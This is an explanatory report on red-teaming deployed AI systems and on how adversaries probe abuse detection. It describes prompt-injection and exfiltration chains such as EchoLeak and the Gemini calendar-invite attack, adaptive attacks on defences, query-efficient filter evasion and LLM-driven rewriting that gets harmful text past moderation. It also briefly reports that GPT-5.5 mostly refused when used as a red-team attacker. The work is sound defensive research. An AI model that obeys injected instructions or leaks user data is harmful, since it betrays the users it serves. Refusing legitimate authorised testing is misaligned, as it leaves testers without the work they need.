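# Scaling red-teaming and the search for weaknesses in deployed AI systems

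## Red-teaming a deployed AI system and what scaling it requires

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. The attackers, called the red team, increasingly work alongside programs that write and send attacks. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as organised testing for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and together with the system's developers. An AI system in this sense is a model plus the product around it: instructions, data sources, tools, filters, user accounts and logs.

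Benchmarking is one of three practices that resemble red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests, which makes it good for comparing models on the same questions, but it covers only harms that someone thought of before writing the questions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), therefore distinguishes benchmarking from red-teaming, which can find new harms and fit its attacks to the product being tested.

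Penetration testing is the older practice of attacking conventional software and networks. In NIST's entry for *penetration testing*, evaluators mimic real attacks to get around the security features of an application, system or network, usually by combining several vulnerabilities. The trade outlet SC Media says AI red-teaming is less repeatable, because an exploit against ordinary software works the same way every time, while a model may answer the same prompt differently on the next run. A red team therefore has to repeat an attack to learn how often it works. But SC Media overstates the difference between the two practices when it treats success against AI as manipulating outputs and never as gaining system privileges. Microsoft's team found a flaw outside the model in a video-processing AI product. The product ran an outdated media component, through which an attacker could have reached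 internal resources and gained higher privileges.

Monitoring means watching the live service after release, and NIST counts everything from incident monitoring to field studies as part of it. A red team knows when its attack takes place and what it was supposed to achieve, whereas the people who monitor a service have to notice unannounced attacks. They also see attacks that no tester thought of, though by then a user may have been harmed. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem, so a company needs both testing and monitoring.

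### An email assistant as the target

Some AI assistants read a person's messages, search their files and send replies. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines 63 email applications of this general kind and describes three parts that they typically share. A language model interprets the request and selects the next step. A software framework assembles the text that the model receives and carries out the actions that the model proposes, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly. An email service stores the messages and sends new ones.

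The assistant's actions at each step therefore depend on the developer's instructions, the user's request, the mailbox content the framework has retrieved so far, and the available tools. A stranger who knows only the user's address can add content to the mailbox by sending an email. The permissions the user has granted limit the damage this can do. For example, if the assistant can draft replies but cannot send them, a stranger's email cannot make it send anything.

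Four kinds of misuse show how differently an adversary can approach this one product.

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the model's rules forbid. If the model refuses to write a letter that tricks a pensioner into revealing her bank details, for example, the user might ask for the same letter as a scene in a novel.

In a direct prompt injection, the user also types the attack, but aims it at the developer's instructions. For example, the company might tell the assistant to ask for confirmation before it writes to more than fifty people, and the user might enter text that makes the model ignore that rule.

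An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in material that the assistant reads. For example, a stranger sends the user an email, and when the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the model treats a passage in that email as an instruction. It searches the user's files for a contract and sends it to the stranger. The user has done nothing wrong and may not notice.

Finally, someone can misuse the service without deceiving the model. For example, a fraudster might open forty accounts and have the assistant write friendly replies to people he has met online. Each reply is harmless on its own, but the pattern across the accounts reveals the fraud, and a model that processes one conversation at a time has no access to that pattern. Catching him is the job of abuse detection, which uses classifiers, rules and human reviewers to look for misuse and the accounts behind it.

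Researchers draw these boundaries differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) sorts attacks by who opposes whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, and in a prompt injection, a bad actor works against the user. By that criterion, a direct injection looks more like a jailbreak. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) classes it as prompt injection because the user's text overrides instructions that should have had priority.

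The example also shows why a red team has to test the whole system. A team that tested only the model, in a chat window, would probably find the jailbreak. It could not find out whether a stranger's email can get a contract out of the company, because the chat window has no mailbox, no files and no way to send anything. It would also learn nothing about the forty accounts. And if the company required the user to approve every outgoing message, the injection might well fail even though the model was just as easy to mislead.

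Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming has concentrated on flaws in individual models and neglected how models interact with users and their surroundings. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that attacks developed against a bare model may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore filters and databases miss weaknesses that adversaries can use. Testing the model alone is still useful because many products may use the same model, and a weakness in it can affect all of them. Majumdar and colleagues therefore propose red-teaming both the model and the wider system in which it is used.

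### Success rates, budgets and attackers who adapt

Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define this as the fraction of attacks that a judge counted as successful, and add that the precise meaning varies between studies and even within them. The most important thing to know about a success rate is whether it counts attempts or scenarios. A scenario is a set task, such as getting the assistant to send a particular contract to an outside address. The attempt budget is the number of tries the attacker gets at it.

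Suppose a red team makes ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, each in a different scenario. The attack success rate is 5% if measured by attempt and 50% if measured by scenario. Wallace and colleagues measure the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, and plot it against the number of attempts. The announcement of the same work, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), also gives rates averaged over all attempts. Both measures are legitimate, but they should not be compared directly with each other.

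The number of attempts matters a lot when single attempts rarely succeed. If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance with ten attempts and a 63% chance with a hundred.

Real tries are seldom independent, because attackers adapt, changing the attack after seeing how the target responds. If a filter stops the first email, the next one avoids whatever seems to have triggered it. Nasr and colleagues found that developers commonly test defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or with generic attack programs not adjusted to the defence. When the researchers tuned their own attacks to twelve published defences, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers of most of these defences had originally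 reported attack success rates near zero. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can try again.

### One open path is enough

The company behind the email assistant has to secure every path an adversary could use, because the adversary needs only one to work. Messages, attachments and shared files can all carry text to the model, and the chat box and sign-up page are open to anyone who wants an account. If there are twenty paths and the company has a 95% chance of securing each, independently of the others, it has about a 36% chance of securing them all. Nasr and colleagues apply a similar standard to a single defence, which they do not call robust if any adaptive attack defeats it.

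Along a single path, however, the odds favour the defender, because the attacker has to get through every stage. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant. A contestant's email had to reach the model, escape the detectors, and make the model call the sending tool with the right contents. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, which yielded 208,095 distinct prompts. Roughly 29,000 of those triggered the tool, and only about 3,000 also evaded the defences. The layers of defence clearly made attacks harder, but the contest imposed no penalty for failure, and 3,000 working prompts are far more than an adversary needs.

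Bullwinkel and colleagues hold that no system is proof against an opponent with enough resources, and that the sensible aim is to make an attack require more effort and resources than it is worth. A path that takes a month of skilled work and reveals only someone's newsletter subscriptions is technically open but hardly usable, because few adversaries would bother with it.

### What there is to scale

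Majumdar and colleagues trace the name "red team" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first mainly to look for conventional security flaws and for inputs that fooled older machine-learning models. In February 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues) used one language model to write questions for another and a classifier to grade the replies. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. After the release of ChatGPT later that year, companies began connecting such models to databases and other tools, so a failure could do more harm than a bad reply. By July 2026, OpenAI had trained an attacker against models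 that were learning to resist it at the same time, using computing power on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs (the training that follows a model's initial training on text).

OpenAI says it built that attacker because people take a long time to design and run exercises, and cannot produce attacks in the volume and variety that training requires. This reason concerns the number of attempts, which is only one of four quantities a company may need to increase. The others are the number of products and versions it covers, the number of paths into each that it tests, and its capacity to judge and repair what the tests find. Each can increase without the others.

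Suppose the red team sends 1,000 attack emails to one version of the assistant, with every attack in the body of the message. Twenty succeed, and two engineers can check and repair that many in two weeks. The company then buys an automated attacker and sends 100,000 emails. If the success rate holds, 2,000 will succeed, and the engineers will need almost four years to handle them at the same pace. Many of the 2,000 will exploit the same flaw, but someone has to work out which ones do. The team also still hasn't tested attacks placed in attachments or shared files.

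More attempts do not guarantee more variety either. One of the attackers that Perez and colleagues trained drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but it kept repeating a question that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

If the red team instead adds attachments and shared files but still makes only 1,000 attempts, each of the three paths gets about 333. The team will find some weaknesses in the new paths, but with fewer attempts on the original one, it may miss rare weaknesses it would have caught there. The results still apply to only one version of the assistant. When the company replaces the underlying model or lets the assistant delete messages, the red team has to find out which of its old results still hold. Repeating the same 1,000 attacks on every release would test each version, but it would not add new ideas for attacks or cover the company's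 other products. Microsoft's team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the growth in volume and scope had made fully manual testing impractical.

Hiring ten more engineers would clear the queue of findings but uncover no new weaknesses, and hiring is harder than buying computing time. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that a language model can grade simple cases, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but they turn to specialists for medicine or cybersecurity. Repair is another constraint. At Microsoft the red team only identifies risks and the product teams have to develop the remedies, so a more productive red team can lengthen the product teams' queue. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red-teaming becomes a performance unless an organisation tracks the findings, fixes them in order of risk and checks that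 the fixes have not caused new problems.

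## How adversaries probe abuse-detection systems

A fraudster who runs forty accounts on an email assistant has to get past abuse detection. He cannot see how the detection works, but he can probe it by sending messages and watching what happens to them. Spammers probed email filters this way long before chatbots existed, and much of the theory of probing comes from work on spam.

### The probing loop

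The adversary obtains some accounts, sends several versions of the same message and notes how the service reacts to each. He infers what triggers the defence, then runs the operation with whatever seems to get through, perhaps using new wording, fresh accounts or a slower pace. When that stops working, he starts again.

An adversary learns more from some of a service's reactions than from others. If the service blocks a message, the adversary knows immediately that this version failed and can compare it with one that passed. If the service also gives its reason, the adversary has less to guess. A delay is harder to interpret, because a message that arrives two hours late may have waited for a human reviewer or for a busy server. A platform can also accept a post and quietly show it to fewer people. The adversary then has to notice that fewer people respond, and even then can't easily tell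 whether the platform suppressed the post or people found it dull.

When a service closes an adversary's account, he learns that it detected something wrong, but usually not whether the cause was the last message, the fifty before it or the payment card. If eleven of his accounts close on the same afternoon, he can infer that the service has connected them, and he will look for what they had in common. With an AI assistant, he also sees the model's replies, though he can't easily tell a refusal by the model from a block by a filter around it.

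Adversaries can also feed a defence false information. Many services retrain their spam and abuse classifiers on user reports. Suppose honest users report 200 scam messages in a week, while a fraudster's forty accounts each mark ten similar messages as legitimate. The classifier then trains on 200 examples labelled as scams and 400 labelled as harmless, and it may start letting the scam through. The same accounts could report a competitor's honest newsletter until the filter blocks it.

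A service can give less weight to reports from new accounts, but this also discounts reports from honest newcomers. It can hardly ignore reports altogether, because users can catch content that moderators miss. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built *EvoHarmBench*, a test of moderation systems, from 5,002 texts that moderators of Chinese platforms had missed until users reported them.

### How many answers an adversary needs

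Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many yes-or-no answers an adversary needs to get past a filter. They focused on linear classifiers, which many spam filters used. A linear classifier gives each feature of a message a weight, such as a high weight for a word that often appears in spam, and blocks the message if the weights add up to more than a threshold.

In this model, the adversary has a message he would most like to send, which the filter blocks, and another message that passes. He can submit any message as often as he likes, but learns only whether the filter blocks it. He knows or can guess which features the filter uses, and the filter stays the same throughout. Every change to his ideal message weakens the sales pitch, so he wants the version that passes with the least weakening.

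Lowd and Meek proved that the number of queries an attacker needs grows only polynomially with the number of features, so adding features makes a filter harder to evade, but not exponentially harder. If the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close as they like to the smallest change that evades the filter. If each feature is either present or absent, like a word, and every change counts equally, the attacker can always evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

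The factor of two comes from a simple search. The adversary starts with the message that passes the filter and undoes its differences from his ideal message, keeping each reversal that still lets the message pass. He also tries replacing two changes with a single new one, and stops when neither step works. If some passing version had fewer than half as many changes as his final one, at least one of its changes would have to do more to get the message past the filter than his two weakest combined, so one of his replacements would have worked.

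The adversary needs only one good message, so he doesn't have to work out the whole filter, or even which features can affect its outcome. Lowd and Meek showed that, with present-or-absent features, deciding whether a particular feature can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to a wider family of classifiers, which divide all possible messages into two regions, at least one of them convex. A region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The family includes some anomaly detectors, which accept everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour. Mapping the whole boundary of such a region can take exponentially many queries in the number of features, but an attacker needs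 only polynomially many to find one message that passes and differs little from the one they want to send, at least when the difference is measured by adding up the separate changes.

An adversary who learns only whether a message passes or fails can use binary search to find how much he must change it. Suppose a message fails with no changes and passes with 1,000 units of change in some direction. The adversary tries 500 units, and either result halves the range he has to search. After ten tries, he knows the limit to within one unit.

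Lowd and Meek also tried their method on spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated adversary could add or remove only ordinary English words from a list of either 23,000 or 1,000. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and word list, and the worst case took nearly 6.5 million. The median number of changed words ranged from 10 to 34. In 16% of the runs against one type of filter and 28% against the other, the adversary never found a first word that made a difference, and the medians exclude those runs.

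These numbers are rough guides to real attacks and could be too high or too low. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and say that someone who knew the field could succeed with far fewer queries. But their theory assumes the adversary can make unlimited free queries to a filter that never changes, and they left open how well the method would work against one that its owner frequently retrains. The result also does not hold for every classifier. If a filter accepts exactly two messages and the adversary knows only one, he can find the other only by luck or by trying an enormous number of possibilities.

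Nelson and colleagues point to another gap between theory and practice. An adversary who starts every search from the attack he wants to carry out makes his intentions fairly easy to infer. Their mathematical analysis can ignore this because it doesn't include a defender who closes the adversary's account.

### What a probe costs

The most important missing quantity is the price of a query. Suppose an adversary needs 5,000 queries to find a message that works, and an account costs $0.50. If each account survives 50 queries, the adversary needs 100 accounts and pays $50. If the service closes accounts after five queries, the adversary needs 1,000 accounts and pays $500, ten times as much, even though the filter is no better.

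A service can raise the adversary's costs by linking accounts. Suppose he buys accounts in batches of twenty that share a device, and the service closes the whole batch as soon as it catches one. If he uses the accounts one after another, each batch gives him five probes instead of a hundred. To make 5,000 probes, he then needs 20,000 accounts, which cost $10,000 at 50 cents each. He would do better to buy accounts that each have their own device, phone number and payment card. Even at $5 each, the 1,000 he needs would cost $5,000.

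| Situation | Probes obtained | Accounts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow closure, $0.50 accounts | 50 per account | 100 | $50 |
| Fast closure, $0.50 accounts | 5 per account | 1,000 | $500 |
| Fast closure of linked batches of 20, $0.50 accounts | 5 per batch | 20,000 | $10,000 |
| Fast closure, separate $5 accounts | 5 per account | 1,000 | $5,000 |

Lowd and Meek suggest running queries in parallel. If all twenty accounts in a batch send their five probes before the service reacts, linking the accounts stops none of those probes. But twenty accounts that send similar messages within the same minute are easier to link.

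None of these amounts would deter a fraudster who expects to make $100,000, but a cost of $10,000 might end a scheme that earns $3,000. The same defence can therefore be adequate against one kind of misuse and useless against another.

### Language models that learn from each refusal

An adversary with a language model may need far fewer than 5,000 probes. Jian and colleagues sorted their 5,002 texts, which included gambling promotions, pornography, abuse and spam, into 229 groups with similar aims and wording. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, rewrote all the texts in a group using the same strategy. The moderation model being tested judged each rewrite and gave a short reason. DeepSeek then checked whether the harmful meaning was still recognisable, analysed the failed rewrites and proposed a new strategy. The program kept the new strategy only if it did better.

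Seven leading language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, served as moderators. On average they missed 38.4% of the texts as originally written. After twelve rounds, 80.3% of the texts had a rewrite that passed moderation and kept the original meaning. The success rate rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off. No group contained more than 25 texts, so finding a strategy that works for a whole group takes something like a few hundred judgements. If each $0.50 account allows five probes, 300 judgements would cost $30.

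The comparison with Lowd and Meek isn't exact, because their adversary looked for the smallest disguise that would work and received only yes-or-no answers. In *EvoHarmBench* the attacker also received the moderator's reasons, which is more than many platforms give. The texts were hard cases that had already got past a real moderation system, so the 38.4% figure does not estimate how much harmful content these models miss in general. The test covers only Chinese platforms. It also leaves out harmless messages, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

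The result also depends heavily on the model that does the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek succeeded with 73.0% of the texts and a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, with 39.9%. GPT-5.5 succeeded with 12.3%, largely because it answered most requests with refusals, warnings or harmless text. A red team that used GPT-5.5 as its attacker might therefore overestimate the moderator's robustness.

Jian and colleagues treat their success rates as lower bounds because their automatic check probably undercounted successes. Two human annotators and a supervisor reviewed 438 rewrites that had passed moderation and judged many of them still harmful, although the automatic check had counted them as failures.

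Training on ordinary examples did very little to protect models from the attack. Jian and colleagues trained three smaller models on 5,000 posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against one model and rose slightly against the other two. The attacker kept writing new posts that the training had not covered.

### Finding the accounts behind the messages

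Because wording is easy to change, some defenders look for features that are harder to vary. He and Loh (2026) argue in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* that an organised fraud cannot be large, cheap and widely dispersed at the same time. Software can create thousands of accounts, but fraudsters also have to get the money out, and each additional merchant, driver or bank account that collects it takes separate effort to recruit. They therefore tend to send money from many accounts through a few recipients.

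He and Loh work at Grab, a ride-hailing and payments company in Southeast Asia, and tested the idea on a fraud there in late 2025. Thousands of fake passengers used promotional codes to pay for invented trips, and complicit drivers collected the fares. Using a promotion is weak evidence of fraud. On one day at the height of the attack, a rule flagging everyone who used one would have raised more than 20,000 alerts, and only about 16% of those users were confirmed fraudsters.

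He and Loh counted promotions by driver instead. If 10% of all trips use a promotion, a driver with 400 trips should have about 40 of them, with a standard deviation of six. A driver with 360 is more than 50 standard deviations above the expected number. The method lowers the scores of drivers with few trips, whose percentages can be high by chance. It also sets its alarm level well above the highest scores seen when there was no attack, because fraudulent trips resemble one another too closely for the usual probability tables to apply.

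At the threshold He and Loh recommend, the method flagged 59 drivers and 3,196 passengers who had ridden with them. Human reviewers had confirmed 2,994 of those passengers (93.7%) as fraudsters. A lower threshold caught almost every known fraudster who had used a promotion, and 91.0% of its flags were correct, but it flagged 328 accounts that reviewers had not confirmed, compared with 202 at the recommended threshold. Most of the benefit seems to come from grouping passengers by driver. In a later analysis, ranking drivers only by their number of promotional trips identified the same drivers at the recommended threshold.

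These figures, which come from replaying old data, are stronger evidence than what happened after Grab switched the system on. The company had already suppressed the attack in late November by pausing some promotions. The system went live on 19 December, as promotions were returning, and other new rules ran alongside it. The fraud never returned to its autumn level, but nobody can tell how much the new method contributed.

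A second case, involving credit-card fraud, shows how hard such results are to score. Only 17% of the flagged users were on the police's incomplete list of fraudsters. About 15 months later, He and Loh checked 20 of the others, chosen at random, and found that the company had deactivated all 20 accounts. They now estimate that at least 87% of the flagged users were fraudsters.

The method works only if the platform can see where the money goes. Grab can, because it handles both the trips and the payments. A company that runs an email assistant would probably never see the bank account where a fraudster's victims send money, so it would have to rely on other connections, such as a shared payment card, device or writing style.

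### Accounts that come back

Closing an account also does little if its owner opens another. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) examines 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts, each made up of a banned account and the next one the same person opened. Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days of the ban. The new accounts lasted a median of three and a half days, compared with 18 days for the accounts they replaced, so bans did seem to hinder these people. But 31.8% of the new accounts outlasted the old ones. The people behind these longer-lasting accounts swore less than before and chose less similar usernames, although they went back to many of the same pages.

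The study includes only people whom Wikipedia caught at least twice. It leaves out anyone who returned and was never recognised, so true survival times are probably longer. Niverthi and colleagues cite a statistic from Reddit that moderators there identify only 10% of ban evaders.

The software could often recognise a returning evader after three edits. Given a randomly chosen evader and a randomly chosen honest newcomer, it scored the evader higher about 85% of the time. But the test data contained about 57 honest accounts for every evader. At that ratio, if a detector of this quality caught 80% of evaders and wrongly flagged 10% of honest accounts, it would flag about seven honest people for every evader it caught.

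Political influence campaigns are harder to spot because people often run the accounts by hand. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (Saeed, Ali and colleagues, 2021) started from 335 accounts that Reddit had identified as Russian-sponsored. These accounts replied to one another and shared the same articles more often than ordinary users did. Among 53,763 accounts that had interacted with them or posted under the same titles, the software found 1,248 that behaved similarly. About 66% of these showed some further sign of manipulation, such as a later suspension by Reddit or deleted posts, though honest users delete posts too. The remaining third showed no such sign.

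Evidence becomes weaker as a search moves further from confirmed cases. In *Cross-National Information Attacks*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) started with 70 known accounts in the comment sections of a South Korean news portal and identified 23,998 suspected ones among about four million users. They state that these are model predictions that nobody has individually verified. Researchers can use such a list to study how campaigns change over the years, but a platform that closed all 23,998 accounts would be punishing people only because their accounts resembled known ones.

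### What the defender can change, and what honest users pay

A service can reveal less in its reactions. It might say that a message broke the rules on fraud without saying which phrase caused the problem, or say nothing at all. An honest user whose message disappears then can't correct it and has little to put in an appeal. Kim and colleagues note that users often contest penalties, and that moderators find it hard to justify them without evidence. Their system marks the words on which each judgement is based, which would help both a user who is appealing and an adversary. A reasonable compromise is to show the detailed evidence to the reviewer who decides the appeal and tell the user only the general rule, though an honest user may still find that unsatisfactory.

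Hiding reasons also protects a service only from adversaries who have to practise on it. Jian and colleagues submitted rewrites they had tuned against one moderator, unchanged, to another, and roughly half got through. An adversary could therefore practise on a model they run themselves, without risking account closure, and submit only the best results to the real service.

Defenders can also make a system's reactions less informative by randomising them. If a filter only sometimes blocks a given borderline message, the adversary has to send it several times to learn anything. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes research in which the defender's best policy tended to be either to choose among classifiers uniformly at random or not to randomise at all. Choosing uniformly uses worse classifiers as often as better ones, so honest users would face more mistakes and get different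 results for the same message.

Delayed enforcement makes it harder for a fraudster to learn what got him caught. If he sends fifty variants of a letter over a week and loses his account on Friday, he can't tell which one gave him away. But by then the others have reached their targets. According to He and Loh, organised fraudsters hurry to take their money out before anyone notices, so a week's delay might give them all the time they need. Delay makes more sense against a slow campaign, or when the service can quietly limit the harm while it waits, for example by holding back payments, though some honest people will also have their payments held back without being told why.

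Linking accounts can punish people for innocently sharing a device or connection. Family members may use one device, and everyone in a student residence may appear to have the same internet address. Grab's system reduces this risk by giving a list of suspects to human analysts, who decide whether to block them, and users can appeal. Reviewing 59 drivers is easier than reviewing 20,000 separate passengers, but it still takes work, and analysts may be inclined to find an account guilty because it is on the list.

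Finally, a service can make accounts more expensive, for example by requiring a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity. In the earlier example, raising the price of an account from $0.50 to $5 multiplied the adversary's costs by ten, just as closing accounts ten times faster did. An honest user has to meet such a requirement only once, but for some even that is too much. Niverthi and colleagues point out that Wikipedia does not demand personal details because some contributors would risk their careers or even their safety if others discovered who they were. A less intrusive precaution is to restrict new accounts, for example to ten messages a day, and raise the limit as they age. This inconveniences honest newcomers for a few weeks but doesn't require them to identify themselves.

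### Getting through can cost an adversary his audience

A message reworded to pass a filter may become less effective. For example, an advertisement for a gambling site that evades the moderator won't recruit many new customers if only regular gamblers can decipher it. Lowd and Meek's theory represents this loss as a penalty for each changed word, and *EvoHarmBench* counts a rewrite as a failure if the harmful meaning has disappeared. Many early rewrites in *EvoHarmBench* were either too explicit to pass or too obscure to understand, and it took several rounds to find a balance.

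New accounts also start with no followers. Niverthi and colleagues cite research showing that people who moved to Gab, a smaller social network, after Twitter banned them for toxic behaviour became more active but lost their audience. Fraudsters on Grab would face a similar loss if they tried to escape detection by spreading their trips over many more drivers, because they would have to recruit each driver and presumably give each one a share of the proceeds.

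A defender should measure how much harm gets through as well as how many messages do. If a stricter filter reduces the number of scam letters that get through by only 10%, but the remaining letters are so garbled that half as many people answer them, the filter has worked better than the 10% figure suggests. A message's reach matters less for other kinds of misuse. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from an AI assistant needs no audience and may be satisfied with an awkwardly written answer.

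### What a red team has to copy

A test that sends single messages to a classifier can measure how often it recognises them, but not how long an account stays open, how many others are shut down with it or what the adversary learns along the way. To measure these, a red team needs a realistic supply of accounts. For the email assistant, it might open 200, some sharing a device or payment card and others with nothing in common, and let the testers see only what a customer would see. Testers who can read the internal logs or the moderator's full reasons will find a way past detection faster than an outsider would.

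Testers also need patience. Saeed and colleagues describe influence accounts that post harmless material for a while before they start on politics. On Wikipedia, the original accounts of banned users who later returned had lasted 18 days, with a median of seven hours between edits, whereas those of banned users who did not return had lasted four hours, with three minutes between edits. A red team that attacks within hours of opening an account is imitating the users Wikipedia caught quickly. It should also use some accounts normally for several weeks before attacking, and open new ones when the service closes the old.

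The staff who review suspicious accounts should not know which ones belong to the test, so that the defence reacts as it would to a real customer. A few people must know, to prevent real harm and to keep the red team's messages and reports out of the data the company later uses to train its classifiers. The company should also follow a comparison group of ordinary accounts, including those of people who share a household or travel a lot. Otherwise it could do well on the test by closing every account that looks slightly unusual.

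The team can then report how many probes, accounts, dollars and days it took to find something that worked, and how long it kept working. A fraud that takes $400 and three weeks to develop but would earn only $200 before the service closed the accounts is not worth attempting. If the same $400 buys a method that works for six months, the company has a serious problem, even if its classifier blocks 99% of the messages in a fixed test.

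## Listing what AI features expose and choosing what to test

A company with thirty AI features can't spend weeks probing each one. It has to choose which to test, and it needs a list of what it runs to choose well. *AI Red Teaming*, guidance from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), advises companies to start by identifying every AI system in operation. It then advises them to rate each system's risk by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and the harm it could do, and to make someone clearly responsible for the system.

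### What to record about each feature

Those ratings depend on facts that a company may never have collected in one place. Six kinds of entry, shown here for an email assistant, cover most of these facts.

| What to list | Examples |
|---|---|
| Untrusted material the feature reads | Emails, attachments, shared files, calendar invitations, text carried in a link |
| Private data it can reach | Messages, files, contacts, earlier conversations |
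| Actions it can take | Search, draft, send, delete, create a calendar event |
| Memory | Preferences and facts it keeps from one conversation to the next |
| Channels by which data can leave | Sent mail, shared calendar entries, images in its answers, connections its tools make |
| Components it shares with other products | Model, search index, filters, the web page that displays answers |

Untrusted material means anything an outsider can write, even if the developers didn't think of it as input. Private data means everything the feature could retrieve, which is usually far more than it needs for any one request.

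Developers can normally name the channels they built for sending data out, but they are less likely to notice when an ordinary action can also send data out. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack that the security company Miggo developed against Google's assistant. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in its description. When the victim later asks Gemini about the day's meetings, Gemini creates a new event, writes a summary of the victim's private meetings in it, and gives the victim a harmless answer. The attacker could read that summary in many company calendars. Google has since fixed the flaw. A team that listed "create an event" only as an action, and not also as a way for data to leave, would have missed it.

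Some channels remain open after developers believe they have closed them. ChatGPT runs code in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no connection to the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt*, researchers at Check Point found that it could still make DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into a network address, and that these could carry a user's data to an outside server. OpenAI fixed this after the researchers reported it. In Claude, the code environment could connect only to Anthropic's own service. Even a connection to the provider can leak data if strangers can open accounts there. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* explains how researchers at Oasis used this connection to upload a victim's data to the attacker's own Anthropic account.

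Design documents are therefore only a starting point for the inventory. Someone also has to run each feature on a test account, record the connections it makes, and try to get it to open connections it shouldn't.

Memory should have its own row because an attack can continue after the conversation where it began. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported on CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's persistent memory. For each feature with a memory, the team should record who can make it save something and which other features read what it saves. Without that information, a tester who starts every trial with a fresh account will miss any delayed effect.

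### Why one connection adds many paths

Suppose an assistant reads four kinds of untrusted material, can reach three stores of private data, and can send data out through five channels. An attack that steals data needs one of each, so there are 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 possible paths.

The company then connects a second mailbox. Strangers can write to it, it holds private messages, and the assistant can send from it, so each of the three numbers goes up by one. There are now 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 paths, twice as many as before. An instruction in an old shared file can make the assistant search the new mailbox, and a message in the new mailbox can make it search the old files. If the connection's developers test only whether a message in the new mailbox can make the assistant take other messages from that mailbox and send them out through it, they have covered one of the 60 new paths.

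Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) describes ZombieAgent, an injection technique that could make ChatGPT leak data from services linked through OpenAI's connectors, such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. Zvika Babo of the security company Radware found the technique and reported it in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in December. Each connector was useful by itself, but together they increased what an attacker could gain from one successful injection.

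### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a well-documented example of a complete attack path through a widely used product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found the vulnerability. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the steps.

An outsider sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business. Microsoft had a classifier to stop prompt injections before they reached the model, but the email addressed its instructions to the employee and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let it through.

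The email then sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question. A search component collects material that seems relevant, and the attack works only if that material includes the email. The researchers made this more likely by writing a long email that covered many subjects employees ask about.

The model now receives the outsider's text together with the question and the employee's private material. It follows the instructions in the email, picking out the most sensitive information and writing it into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but the filter didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.

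When the answer appeared, the employee's browser tried to load the image without waiting for a click. The one remaining defence was a list of sites from which the page could load images. The attacker's server was not on it, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the private information.

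Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in their academic case study *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send emails on its own. An inventory that listed only the messages a feature can send would have shown no way for data to leave. To find the weakness, a tester had to follow the answer into the browser and then ask what each permitted site would do with a request.

Aim Labs reached the final version of its attack in stages. The first version required the employee to click a link. A later one used a SharePoint service and required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The researchers then kept searching the list of permitted sites and found the Teams service, which required neither action. If they had stopped after the first success, they would have reported a much less serious problem.

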